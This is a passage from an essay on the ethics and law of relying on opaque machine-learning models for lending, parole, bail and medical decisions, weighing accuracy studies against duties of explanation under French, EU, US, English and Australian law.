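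Speed and low cost seldom pass the first test, because a computer can apply a short list of rules at least as fast as it can run a neural network. Accuracy is more likely to pass.

### Whether opacity buys accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin calls it a myth that accurate models have to be opaque. One of Rudin's examples is a rule that a program learned from the Broward County records, which was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rule predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

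Rudin also has a general argument, based on the limit to how accurately any model can predict. Some borrowers, for example, default because of a divorce or an illness that no application form could have revealed. When the limit is low, many different models come close to it. Statisticians call these models of nearly equal accuracy the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably includes a model that people can understand.

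Watson and Floridi point out, however, that there is "no logical or statistical guarantee" that interpretable models belong to the set (quoted in Da Silva 2023, *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*). Babic and colleagues add that a good simple model can be hard to find and may not exist. They suggest checking whether a few underlying quantities capture most of the data. For example, a lender might have 300 columns about an applicant's spending that mostly reflect how much money comes in, how much goes out and how regularly, in which case a short rule could work well.

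Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, think mathematics settles the matter against Rudin. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable algorithm can't outperform the best algorithm overall. Requiring explainability therefore either lowers the best possible performance or leaves it unchanged. This is true, but it doesn't show that any performance is lost, and it concerns only the best possible algorithms, so it is little help in choosing between two particular models. Blackman and Veerapen accept that a particular explainable model may outperform a particular opaque one.

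The size of the gap therefore has to be measured, and it depends on the type of data. For tables, such as a bank's records of income and missed payments, the gap is usually small. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, by Buijsman, cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, published in 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of readable model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. The readable models add up one curve per feature, much like the later pneumonia model. The study found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

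This may change. Also in 2025, Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, beat earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A lender that relies on older comparisons could be giving up more accuracy than it realises.

Opaque models are often more accurate than interpretable ones on images and free text. Babic and colleagues say that interpretable models are difficult to build for such data because a single pixel means nothing by itself. In a study published in 2024, Donnelly and colleagues compared Mirai, an opaque model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram, with AsymMirai, a more interpretable version they built. AsymMirai bases its estimate on differences between the left and right breasts and marks where those differences are. On about 210,000 mammograms, its AUC for cancer within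 a year was 0.79, against 0.84 for Mirai. AsymMirai is only partly interpretable, since it keeps Mirai's opaque first stage for processing the images.

### Accurate models and accurate decisions

A more accurate model improves decisions only if the people who use it know when to follow it. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and earned extra money for correct answers. After giving an initial answer, they saw the output of an AI system that was right 86% of the time and could change their answer. People without the system were right 55.5% of the time and people with it 53.9%, because those who disagreed with the system kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

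In a study by Dell'Acqua, by contrast, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system, and those given a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those given one with 75%. They spent less time on each candidate and clicked on less of the material, apparently because they trusted the more accurate system to do the work.

Buijsman concludes that people who care only about outcomes should often want explainability too. The studies don't quite establish this, since they varied the accuracy of the advice or whether people received it at all, and didn't compare opaque advice with readable advice. Da Silva cites a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that did look at readable models. People understood simple models better but were no more inclined to follow them when they should have, and were worse at noticing serious mistakes. So a lender can't assume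 that its officers' decisions will be as accurate as either model's test score suggests. It has to compare how often its officers are right with the opaque model and with the short list.

### A difference of 100 people

Suppose the lender compares the two models on 10,000 decisions and finds that the opaque model leads to mistakes in 8% of them and the interpretable one in 9%. Using the opaque model would then mean that 800 people get a mistaken decision instead of 900.

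The net figure understates how many people the choice affects. Both models might be wrong about the same 600 applicants, the opaque model alone about another 200, and the interpretable model alone about another 300. A lender that switched to the opaque model would then correct 300 mistakes but make 200 new ones. The 200 applicants newly misjudged would have received the right decision from a rule the lender understood.

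The difference may also be due to chance. If the lender had tested the models on only 1,000 old cases, it would expect about 80 mistakes from one and 90 from the other, with the models disagreeing about 50 applicants. Two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in five.

Even if the 100 people are real, how much they count depends on which kind of mistake the model avoids and who that mistake would have harmed.

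| | Loans | Parole | Cancer screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake that harms the decision-subject | Refusing someone who would have repaid | Keeping a harmless prisoner in prison | Missing a cancer, or recalling a healthy woman |
| Mistake that mainly harms others | Lending to someone who defaults | Releasing someone who commits another crime | Very few |
| Who bears that second mistake | The lender, though the borrower suffers too | The victims | |
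| Who is owed consideration | The applicant | The prisoner | The patient |

In lending, suppose that 80 of the 100 avoided mistakes are bad loans and 20 are wrongful refusals. With a loss of 900 on a default and a gain of 100 on a repaid loan, the lender is better off by

80 × 900 + 20 × 100 = 74,000,

or 7.40 for each of its 10,000 applicants. Twenty people get loans that they would otherwise have missed, and 80 are spared a default. Against this, the lender decides all 10,000 cases on grounds it can't know. If it keeps the 74,000, it is asking its applicants to put up with worse treatment mostly for its own benefit, which seems a weak reason. If it passes the money on through lower interest rates, the applicants share in the gain and the case is closer, but 7.40 is still a small sum to receive for giving up proper consideration.

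Parole is a harder case because crime victims are neither the decision-maker nor the decision-subject. Suppose that by using an opaque model, a parole board avoids 60 releases that would have led to new crimes and frees 40 prisoners it would otherwise have wrongly kept. The board can't treat preventing those crimes as a mere convenience to itself. But legal systems accept some crime in order to treat people properly. Courts let defendants see the evidence against them, even though prosecutors sometimes drop a case to protect an informant and a guilty person goes free. The board should also ask whether it could prevent many of these crimes in another way, such as closer supervision after release.

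In cancer screening, the patient bears the consequences of nearly all errors and is also the person to whom the clinic owes consideration. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. The opaque model misses 8 of them and recalls 792 healthy women for further tests, while the interpretable model misses 15 and recalls 885. The opaque model again gets 100 fewer people wrong, but here seven of them have a cancer that the interpretable model would miss. Most women would surely want the clinic to use the opaque model. Since the clinic has no reason to favour one woman over another, most of what it owes each woman at this stage is an accurate reading of her mammogram.

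### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail in New York City, became the standard example of how much accuracy might be worth. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until his trial. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that he wouldn't return to court. The researchers used records of 758,027 defendants from 2008 to 2013 and trained a model to predict who would fail to appear. The model was opaque because it combined many small decision trees. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record but not his race.

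The researchers couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, just as a lender can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. But cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. So the researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let the model choose which of them to jail, until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. They knew whether each of these defendants had returned to court, so they could compare the model's choices with the stricter judges' results.

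In a simulation, the model could reduce failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. Judges jailed roughly 260 of every 1,000 defendants, so the second option could have kept about 110 of them out of jail. The model could achieve gains like these while also reducing racial disparities. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and over half of those released failed to appear.

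These results came from a simulation, and no judge had used the model. The model's main target was a single outcome, but a judge may also care about a defendant's job or children. The model also couldn't use anything that a judge saw in court but nobody recorded. Most importantly for the explainability thesis, the headline figures compare an opaque model with judges, not with a readable rule.

In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (2020), Jung and colleagues studied 22 kinds of decision, looking most closely at whether to release defendants before trial. Rules simple enough for a judge to apply in her head were nearly as accurate as complex models, and did much better than judges deciding without them. Much of the gain over judges therefore seems to come from weighing a few relevant facts consistently, which doesn't require an opaque model.

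A 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on bail. When they overruled it, 90% did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. The bail research as a whole gives a parole board good reason to distrust unaided judgment, but only a weak reason to prefer an opaque model to a simple one.

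### Judging a system by its results

Some philosophers would say that this weighing overvalues the duty, because we should evaluate a system by its results. Taylor reaches this view by asking what an explanation would have to contain. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a mortgage because she had no long-term loan history. She may still wonder why loan history counted. It might show how she handles credit, or it might only correlate with wealth, which would be a less fair basis for refusing her. To find out, she needs to know the reason it counted, and Taylor thinks that an opaque system has no reasons to give.

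Taylor therefore recommends looking at the effects of automated decisions. Taylor models this on the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which concerns what women face rather than what misogynists think. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, we can object without first finding a motive. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect fairness and autonomy, and leaves that for a more developed proposal.

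The comparison with Manne shows that bad outcomes can be enough to condemn a practice, but not that good outcomes are enough to clear it, and Taylor needs both. The cloud is also a poor match for a lending system, because nobody chose the cloud or put it in charge of mortgages. A bank that uses loan history can have a reason for doing so, and the duties of consideration apply to the bank. Taylor observes that companies often hide their reasons too, but a company, unlike a cloud, can change that.

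Other writers put reliability first. Buijsman reports that Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors may trust a medical AI system produced by a reliable process, even if nobody can explain its outputs. To count as reliable, the system should fit what experts know about the subject as well as score well on tests. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this condition even if it tested well, because the shape of a face is no indication of crime. This condition is sensible and easy to apply when the only input is a face. It is much harder to apply to a model with hundreds of inputs, because experts can't tell whether the model relies on good indications without knowing which ones it relies on.

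Babic and colleagues offer a more demanding version of the results-first view, in which people can trust a model they don't understand if it is both reliable and justifiable. A model is justifiable if someone can give an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They give the example of Tom, a patient who is low in the queue for a kidney. A post hoc explanation would list the features that mattered in a simplified copy of the model. In their view, Tom should instead hear why his position is right, given how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many good years other patients would gain. They think people have to work this out themselves, because no one should leave moral reasoning to a machine.

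This position has much in common with the explainability thesis. Tom's hospital has to weigh the right considerations, which is most of what a duty of consideration requires. Babic and colleagues also still favour interpretable models, such as decision trees, for critical decisions. They worry mainly that these models don't scale to images, text and other complex data. So they disagree with defenders of the thesis mainly about what to do when no good interpretable model exists.

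In those cases, it matters when the hospital justifies each patient's place. If it works out a full justification for every place before it acts, its doctors have considered each patient, and the model has only suggested an order for them to check. That seems acceptable, and it could still save a lot of work. But if the hospital justifies a place only when somebody appeals, most patients will have a place that nobody has justified. Perhaps Tom's place is defensible because a transplant is unlikely to succeed, but the model put him there because of his postcode. Like Robbins's chess player, the model would be right this time, but the hospital couldn't rely on it in the next case.

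Babic and colleagues could answer that the hospital should justify the whole pattern of decisions in advance. It should try, but a pattern that is fair overall can still include a man who lost his place for no good reason.

### Medicine as the hardest case

The results-first view is most attractive in medicine. Patients go to doctors to get better, and a less accurate tool can kill them. Doctors have also long used treatments they couldn't explain. The bioethicist Alex London, whom Taylor and Buijsman both discuss, argues that putting explanation ahead of accuracy in such a field can lead to missed diagnoses and needless tests.

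Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 on a Swedish trial in which radiologists read the mammograms of more than 100,000 women, with or without an AI system. The system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas. The radiologists who used it found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those who didn't, and recalled only slightly more women. A clinic that refused this help because nobody could follow the system's workings would owe a justification to the women whose cancers it missed as a result.

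The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure nevertheless argues for a strong requirement of explainability, in medicine as elsewhere. As Da Silva presents Maclure's view, organisations should be legally required to be able to explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. The argument rests on public reason, as Binns's account of accountability does. Maclure grants that individual doctors and judges are often opaque, but thinks that institutions make up for this through appeals, reviews and open proceedings, and that opaque AI systems have no equivalent.

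Da Silva replies that medical AI does have one. A new tool may have to pass an ethics board, several stages of clinical trials and a regulator's safety review. A public health system may then assess whether it is worth the money, and doctors must still use it according to professional standards. Each step produces reasons for using the tool and a chance to challenge it, and none has ever required a full account of how a treatment works. Da Silva wants these institutions to require more evidence before tools reach the market and regular outside audits afterwards. Da Silva defends the use of at least lower-risk opaque tools under such checks.

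In one of Da Silva's examples, a tool has performed well on diverse patients in many settings for a long time, and following its advice leads to better health than following the average doctor's. Someone then applies a post hoc method and gets an odd account of which inputs mattered. Da Silva would keep the tool on the market and treat the odd result as a subject for research. That seems right for a tool that detects disease, since the account may be false and withdrawing the tool would certainly do harm. But the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data would also have looked odd, and it was a reason not to use the model to choose who went home. So research into an odd result should be urgent when the tool's advice could change the treatment that made its record look good.

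Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque AI to clinical guidelines. About half of the recommendations in these guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, but doctors use them every day. Doctors consult a guideline, consider the whole patient and then decide, and Blackman and Veerapen think they can treat an opaque model the same way. They add that medicine often lacks explanations, since by some estimates up to two-thirds of patients never get a biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms.

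The comparison with guidelines is a good reply to anyone who thinks doctors may act only on strong evidence. It is a weaker defence of opaque models, because a doctor can read a guideline. If it recommends a drug for adults with high blood pressure, she can see that nobody wrote it with her pregnant patient in mind. She may not know how good the experts' reasons were, but she knows what they recommend and for whom. If an opaque model recommends the same drug, she can't tell from the recommendation whether it accounts for the pregnancy.

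Blackman and Veerapen also don't defend letting a black box decide autonomously. They conclude that patients' fundamental rights and procedural fairness rule this out, and they defend only black boxes that a doctor consults. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* similarly stresses that society expects clinicians to justify their decisions as well as get good results.

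In medicine, the case for relying on opaque models is strongest for detection. A model that finds a shadow on a scan gives the doctor evidence, much as a blood test does, and she and the patient still decide what to do about it. But a recommendation of chemotherapy may depend on a weighting of extra months of life against nausea and pain that the patient would reject if she knew it. An opaque model hides that weighting, and accuracy can't make up for this because no single weighting is correct for every patient.

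Leaving rationing to an opaque model is even harder to justify. Da Silva thinks that opaque tools can meet the usual standard for fair rationing, which requires public decisions, reasons that those affected can accept as relevant, and a chance to appeal. But a hospital that used such a model to rank kidney patients could publish only its reasons for adopting the model, not the reasons for Tom's place in the queue, which are the ones he would want to dispute.

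### What high stakes change

Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024) argue in *Algorithmic decision-making* that a decision with low stakes can give someone a right to an explanation if it belongs to a pattern of decisions with high stakes. They therefore find the Simple Stakes Thesis too simple. This is their name for the common view that a decision calls for an explanation when the stakes are high and not when they are low.

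Suppose 40 online shops use the same scoring model, and over two years all of them refuse to let a customer pay in instalments. One shop won't let her pay for a 60-pound coat in three instalments. She can wait a month for the coat, so that shop seems to owe her very little. But together, these individually trivial refusals make her life considerably harder, because she also can't spread the cost of a fridge or a school uniform, and she has no idea why.

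Munch and colleagues discuss a right to explanation, but the same reasoning applies to duties of consideration. It also makes it hard to say who has breached the duty. No shop has refused her more than once or twice, so each can truthfully say that it did her little harm. The company that sells the score can more easily see the pattern of refusals, and has more reason to find out which factors in its model count against her.

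A critic who adds up the small wrongs done to customers who are refused also has to add up the small benefits of a more accurate model. A model that makes slightly fewer mistakes about who can pay in instalments might help thousands of customers buy things they could afford.

When a single decision has high stakes, it is more important to consider the person properly, but each mistake is also worse. If a wrong decision sends someone to prison for a year, there is a strong duty to consider him properly and a strong reason to use whichever model makes the fewest wrong decisions. Doubling the stakes might double the weight of both and leave the balance unchanged. High stakes can therefore be a reason to choose a model carefully without favoring any particular model.

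The choice depends more on how much accuracy an opaque model adds, and who benefits, than on the stakes. In lending, where the data come in tables, a readable model will probably be almost as accurate, and much of the gain from an opaque one would go to the lender, so the lender should usually give up its opaque model. In cancer screening, the gap in accuracy can be larger and the patient benefits, so the clinic should usually keep its opaque model. The stakes don't explain this difference, because both decisions can change someone's life.

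## Checking what the law requires of the decision-maker

A lender or clinic has legal duties as well as moral ones. Some laws require decision-makers to explain their decisions. A few also forbid them to rely on a system they don't understand, which makes the explainability thesis a legal requirement.

A duty to explain can also amount to a ban on opaque models. If a lender must give every refused applicant the true reasons and can't get them out of its model, it has to stop using the model. Whether the duty has this effect depends on how accurate an explanation has to be and whether complexity counts as an excuse.

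### France's rule on self-learning algorithms

In 2018 the French parliament voted to let officials make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators asked the Constitutional Council, which can review a law before it takes effect, to strike the provision down. They argued that officials would stop judging individual cases. They also objected to "self-learning" algorithms, which can revise the rules they apply, because officials would not know which rules had produced a decision and could not publish them in advance.

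The Council upheld the provision on 12 June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC. It reasoned that officials could use an algorithm only to apply rules and criteria they had set beforehand, so they weren't giving up their power to make the rules. It also relied on safeguards. Officials must tell the person that they used an algorithm and, if she asks, describe its main features. She can appeal, and the officials who hear her appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone. They also may not let an algorithm decide alone if it uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

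The Council dealt with secrecy and complexity separately. If officials can't describe how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, they may not base a decision on that algorithm alone. They must also have enough control over the algorithm to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case. The Council therefore concluded that officials may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval.

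Suppose a benefits office trains a neural network on past claims and then leaves it unchanged. The ban on self-learning algorithms doesn't cover the network, because it no longer revises its rules. But the office couldn't explain in detail how the network handled a particular claim, so it would probably fail the broader requirement. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, supports this reading. It had almost the same wording about explanation, and according to its explanatory note, the aim was to stop officials from making automatic decisions with algorithms that they no longer control and can't explain, such as deep learning. The explanation requirement is now in Article 47 of France's data protection act.

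This is very close to the explainability thesis, because it concerns what officials must understand before they rely on a system. But it is narrower, since it applies only when the algorithm decides alone.

### Airline passengers and the EU's highest court

Four years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reached a similar result in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The case concerned the Passenger Name Record Directive, under which airlines hand over booking data and a police unit in each country searches it for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights association had challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect, according to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). The court upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly.

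The directive lets police units compare passengers with "pre-determined" criteria. The CJEU held that this wording rules out machine-learning systems that can change the criteria, or how much each one counts, without human intervention or review. It also reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program picked out a passenger, an officer can't properly review the match, and the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy in court, especially if he suspects discrimination.

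Suppose a program flags a man because he booked the day before, paid in cash and flew a route that smugglers use. An officer who knows these reasons can find out that he was going to his father's funeral. If she knows only that the program flagged him, she doesn't know what to check. The court also required the criteria to take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as facts against him.

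The court was more tolerant of secrecy. The authorities don't have to show a passenger the criteria during the administrative procedure, as long as he can understand enough about how they work to decide whether to sue. If he does sue, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security.

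It is unclear how much machine learning the judgment forbids. Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023) calls the key passage ambiguous and suggests that police may still be able to use machine learning to set criteria under very strict conditions. Like the French rule, the judgment expressly bans systems that change without supervision, but the argument from opacity applies equally to a neural network that never changes. A sensible compromise would be to let a computer propose criteria, which officers then read, debate and adopt.

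Verfassungsblog also doubts that human review protects much against discrimination, because officers have stereotypes of their own. It expresses more confidence in procedural safeguards, such as clear criteria for the reviewers and records that a court can inspect. These safeguards would also help against a prejudiced officer.

### When a credit score is already a decision

Neither of these rules covers an ordinary private lender. In the EU, the main rule for such a lender is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it.

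The CJEU (2023) decided what counts as such a decision in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights. It also said that its customers made the lending decisions.

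The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU wanted to avoid a gap in which only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, so SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally couldn't, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, and left the German court to decide whether any exception covered SCHUFA.

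This prohibition applies whether or not the model is opaque, so it differs from the explainability thesis. A lender that automatically refuses people using a list of three rules needs an exception just as much as one that uses a neural network. The prohibition is closer to agential duties, although someone who thinks a prisoner is owed a human judgment is unlikely to accept that a contract clause could replace that judgment.

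The German statute in the case is closer to the evidential duties. It allowed businesses to use a score only if the data behind it could be shown, by a recognised statistical method, to be relevant to the behaviour it predicted. It also barred them from using a score based on addresses alone. A model that used the applicant's age as well as her postcode would satisfy this second rule, so the rule offers limited protection against proxies.

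### A mobile phone contract for ten euros a month

The SCHUFA judgment left open how much a scoring company has to explain. The CJEU answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained its assessment sufficiently, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce that ruling.

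The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of automated decisions. A company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a form the person can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the processing doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

Trade secrecy is a stronger ground for withholding information than complexity is. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. An Austrian law normally denied people access whenever it would reveal a business secret, but the EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion.

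The explanation has to describe what the company really did, so the judgment is harder to comply with for a company that uses a black box. This difficulty may be limited, because the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. The lender with the opaque model can work this out by changing an applicant's file and running the model again. It could then truthfully tell the applicant at 14% that it would have refused her even without the missed payment, but it still wouldn't know whether the model had used her postcode as a proxy for her race.

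### The EU AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also applies when a person makes the decision on the basis of an AI system's output. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Someone can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

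Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those in Annex III. The proposal would keep the date for Article 86 but postpone the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, leaving it uncertain whether anyone could use the right before those provisions applied. A lender therefore has to read Article 86 together with the current text of Articles 6 and 113.

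Article 13 of the same Act is closer to the thesis, though it has received less attention from people interested in explanation. It requires companies that provide high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This requirement is meant to inform the decision-maker, whether or not an applicant asks for reasons. But "transparent enough" is vague, and a vendor might argue that a lender can interpret a 14% estimate correctly if it knows how often people with that estimate default, even if nobody knows what produced the estimate.

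### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, she is entitled to the specific principal reasons. The lender can't just tell her that she didn't reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

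The official commentary on Regulation B requires less explanation than many applicants would want. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason for refusing a loan without saying that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time, or why that mattered. But the lender must name the factors that actually led to the refusal, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

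A lender with the short list of rules could easily comply by writing "recent missed payment" and "debts too high for income". A lender with an opaque model would have to work out which factors mattered most. If its post hoc method named the wrong ones, the lender would break the rule even if the letter looked reasonable, and the applicant would be unlikely to find out.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, concluded that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so means they can't give specific and accurate reasons. Under that reading, the duty to explain rules out some opaque models. A circular is only guidance, however, and the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender shouldn't treat its circulars as settled law. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, and neither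 makes an exception for models that are hard to understand.

### Two American cases about secret scores

*State v. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known case about COMPAS, the risk score whose accuracy researchers later tested. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

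Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because the company that owned COMPAS kept its method secret, so he couldn't check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments. It held that Loomis could check his own answers and the public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

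The Wisconsin court did set limits. Judges may not use COMPAS to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether that person can safely live in the community. Reports that include the scores must carry written warnings, including that the company won't disclose how it weights the factors and that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores treat minority defendants fairly.

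So the court tolerated secrecy, as long as judges know about it and have other grounds for the sentence. It did not decide whether judges may rely on a model that is too complex for anyone to understand. Its warnings also have limited practical value, because a judge who learns that a score may be unfair to minority defendants still doesn't know whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or a 5, or to ignore it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court didn't understand COMPAS well enough.

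A federal court in Texas was much less tolerant in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district evaluated teachers partly by a value-added score, as Washington did with IMPACT, and wanted most low-scoring teachers to leave. A software company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its equations and source code secret. The teachers argued that they could lose their jobs over a score they could not check.

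The judge ruled that this claim could go to trial. He noted that a score could be wrong because of anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. But he didn't order SAS to publish its method, which the company could keep secret. If a public body bases important employment decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, he wrote, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy". The case never went to trial, because in October 2017 the district agreed not to fire teachers over value-added scores while those scores remained unverifiable.

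Complexity also came up in the case, although it wasn't the basis of the ruling. The district had told teachers that it couldn't correct one teacher's score without repeating the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's score. So even if the source code had been published, a teacher who proved that her pupils' results contained a mistake might not have got a new score.

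The judge rejected another of the teachers' claims, that the scores were too inaccurate for the district to use at all. The constitutional test for that claim is so lenient that a crude measure can pass it if it has some rational connection to good teaching. On this view, the Constitution protected the teachers' chance to find mistakes in their scores far more than it protected them from a bad measure of teaching. The duties of consideration protect people from both mistaken scores and bad measures.

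### What officials owed people before there were computers

Judges worked out many of these ideas long before anyone sued over an algorithm. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock traders objected that the US Secretary of Agriculture had set their rates without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that this would be unlawful if true, because "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary could let assistants collect and analyse the evidence, but he had to consider it himself before deciding.

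English courts also stop officials from passing a decision to someone the law hasn't authorised to make it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland. The housing minister's policy was to refuse permission unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister refused. The court overturned the refusal because the agriculture minister had, in effect, made a decision that the law gave to the housing minister.

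A parole board that refuses everyone whom a model rates 8 or above is in a similar position to the housing minister. Officials may still adopt general policies. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and a ministry refused it a grant because the ministry's policy was not to pay for items under £25. The House of Lords allowed this, as long as the ministry was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. So the board may have a cut-off, but it must be prepared to hear why a prisoner should be an exception.

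These two rules apply to readable models as well as opaque ones. Opacity matters more for the rule that officials must weigh the relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian minister decided to grant land to an Aboriginal trust without knowing that a mining company had sent his department new information about how the grant would affect the company. His officials had left this out of their summary. The High Court held that he should have considered the most recent and accurate information his department had. A model that reduces a prisoner's file to a single number is also summarising it. If the board can't tell what the model left out, it can't show a court that it considered everything it had to.

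Another Australian case supports the idea behind agential duties, although the taxpayer lost. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official entered details into a computer template, which produced a letter that appeared to tell a taxpayer he would owe no further interest if he paid a lump sum. He paid it, and the tax office then asked for the interest. The majority held that the letter didn't record a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to cancel the interest. The dissenting judge thought this was out of step with how governments now work. If courts applied the majority's view generally, many automated decisions, including ones that people had relied on, would be invalid unless a statute authorised them.

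Galetta and Hofmann (2023) think in *Evolving AI-based automation* that European administrations can use AI while respecting these older principles. A law should first set out in some detail what the system may do. Officials must then explain each decision in detail, especially what information and data they used. Galetta and Hofmann treat these reasons as a precondition for any human review, since a reviewer can't correct a decision without knowing what it was based on.

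### Where the law and the moral thesis part

The table applies some of these rules to three arrangements. The entries are inferences, since no court has considered exactly these cases.

| Rule | A readable list decides alone | An unchanging opaque model decides alone | An officer decides after seeing an opaque score |
|---|---|---|---|
| French rule for officials | Allowed, with safeguards | Probably forbidden | Not covered, if she really decides |
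| Article 22 of the GDPR | Needs an exception | Needs an exception | Covered if she draws strongly on the score |
| US credit rules | Allowed if the lender gives specific reasons | Allowed if the reasons are also accurate | Allowed if the reasons are also accurate |
| Explainability thesis | No objection from opacity | A weighty objection | An objection that grows with her reliance |

The GDPR restricts the use of the readable list more than the thesis does, while the US credit rules restrict the use of the opaque model less than the thesis does. The GDPR also lets an applicant consent to an automated decision, although that consent may matter little morally.

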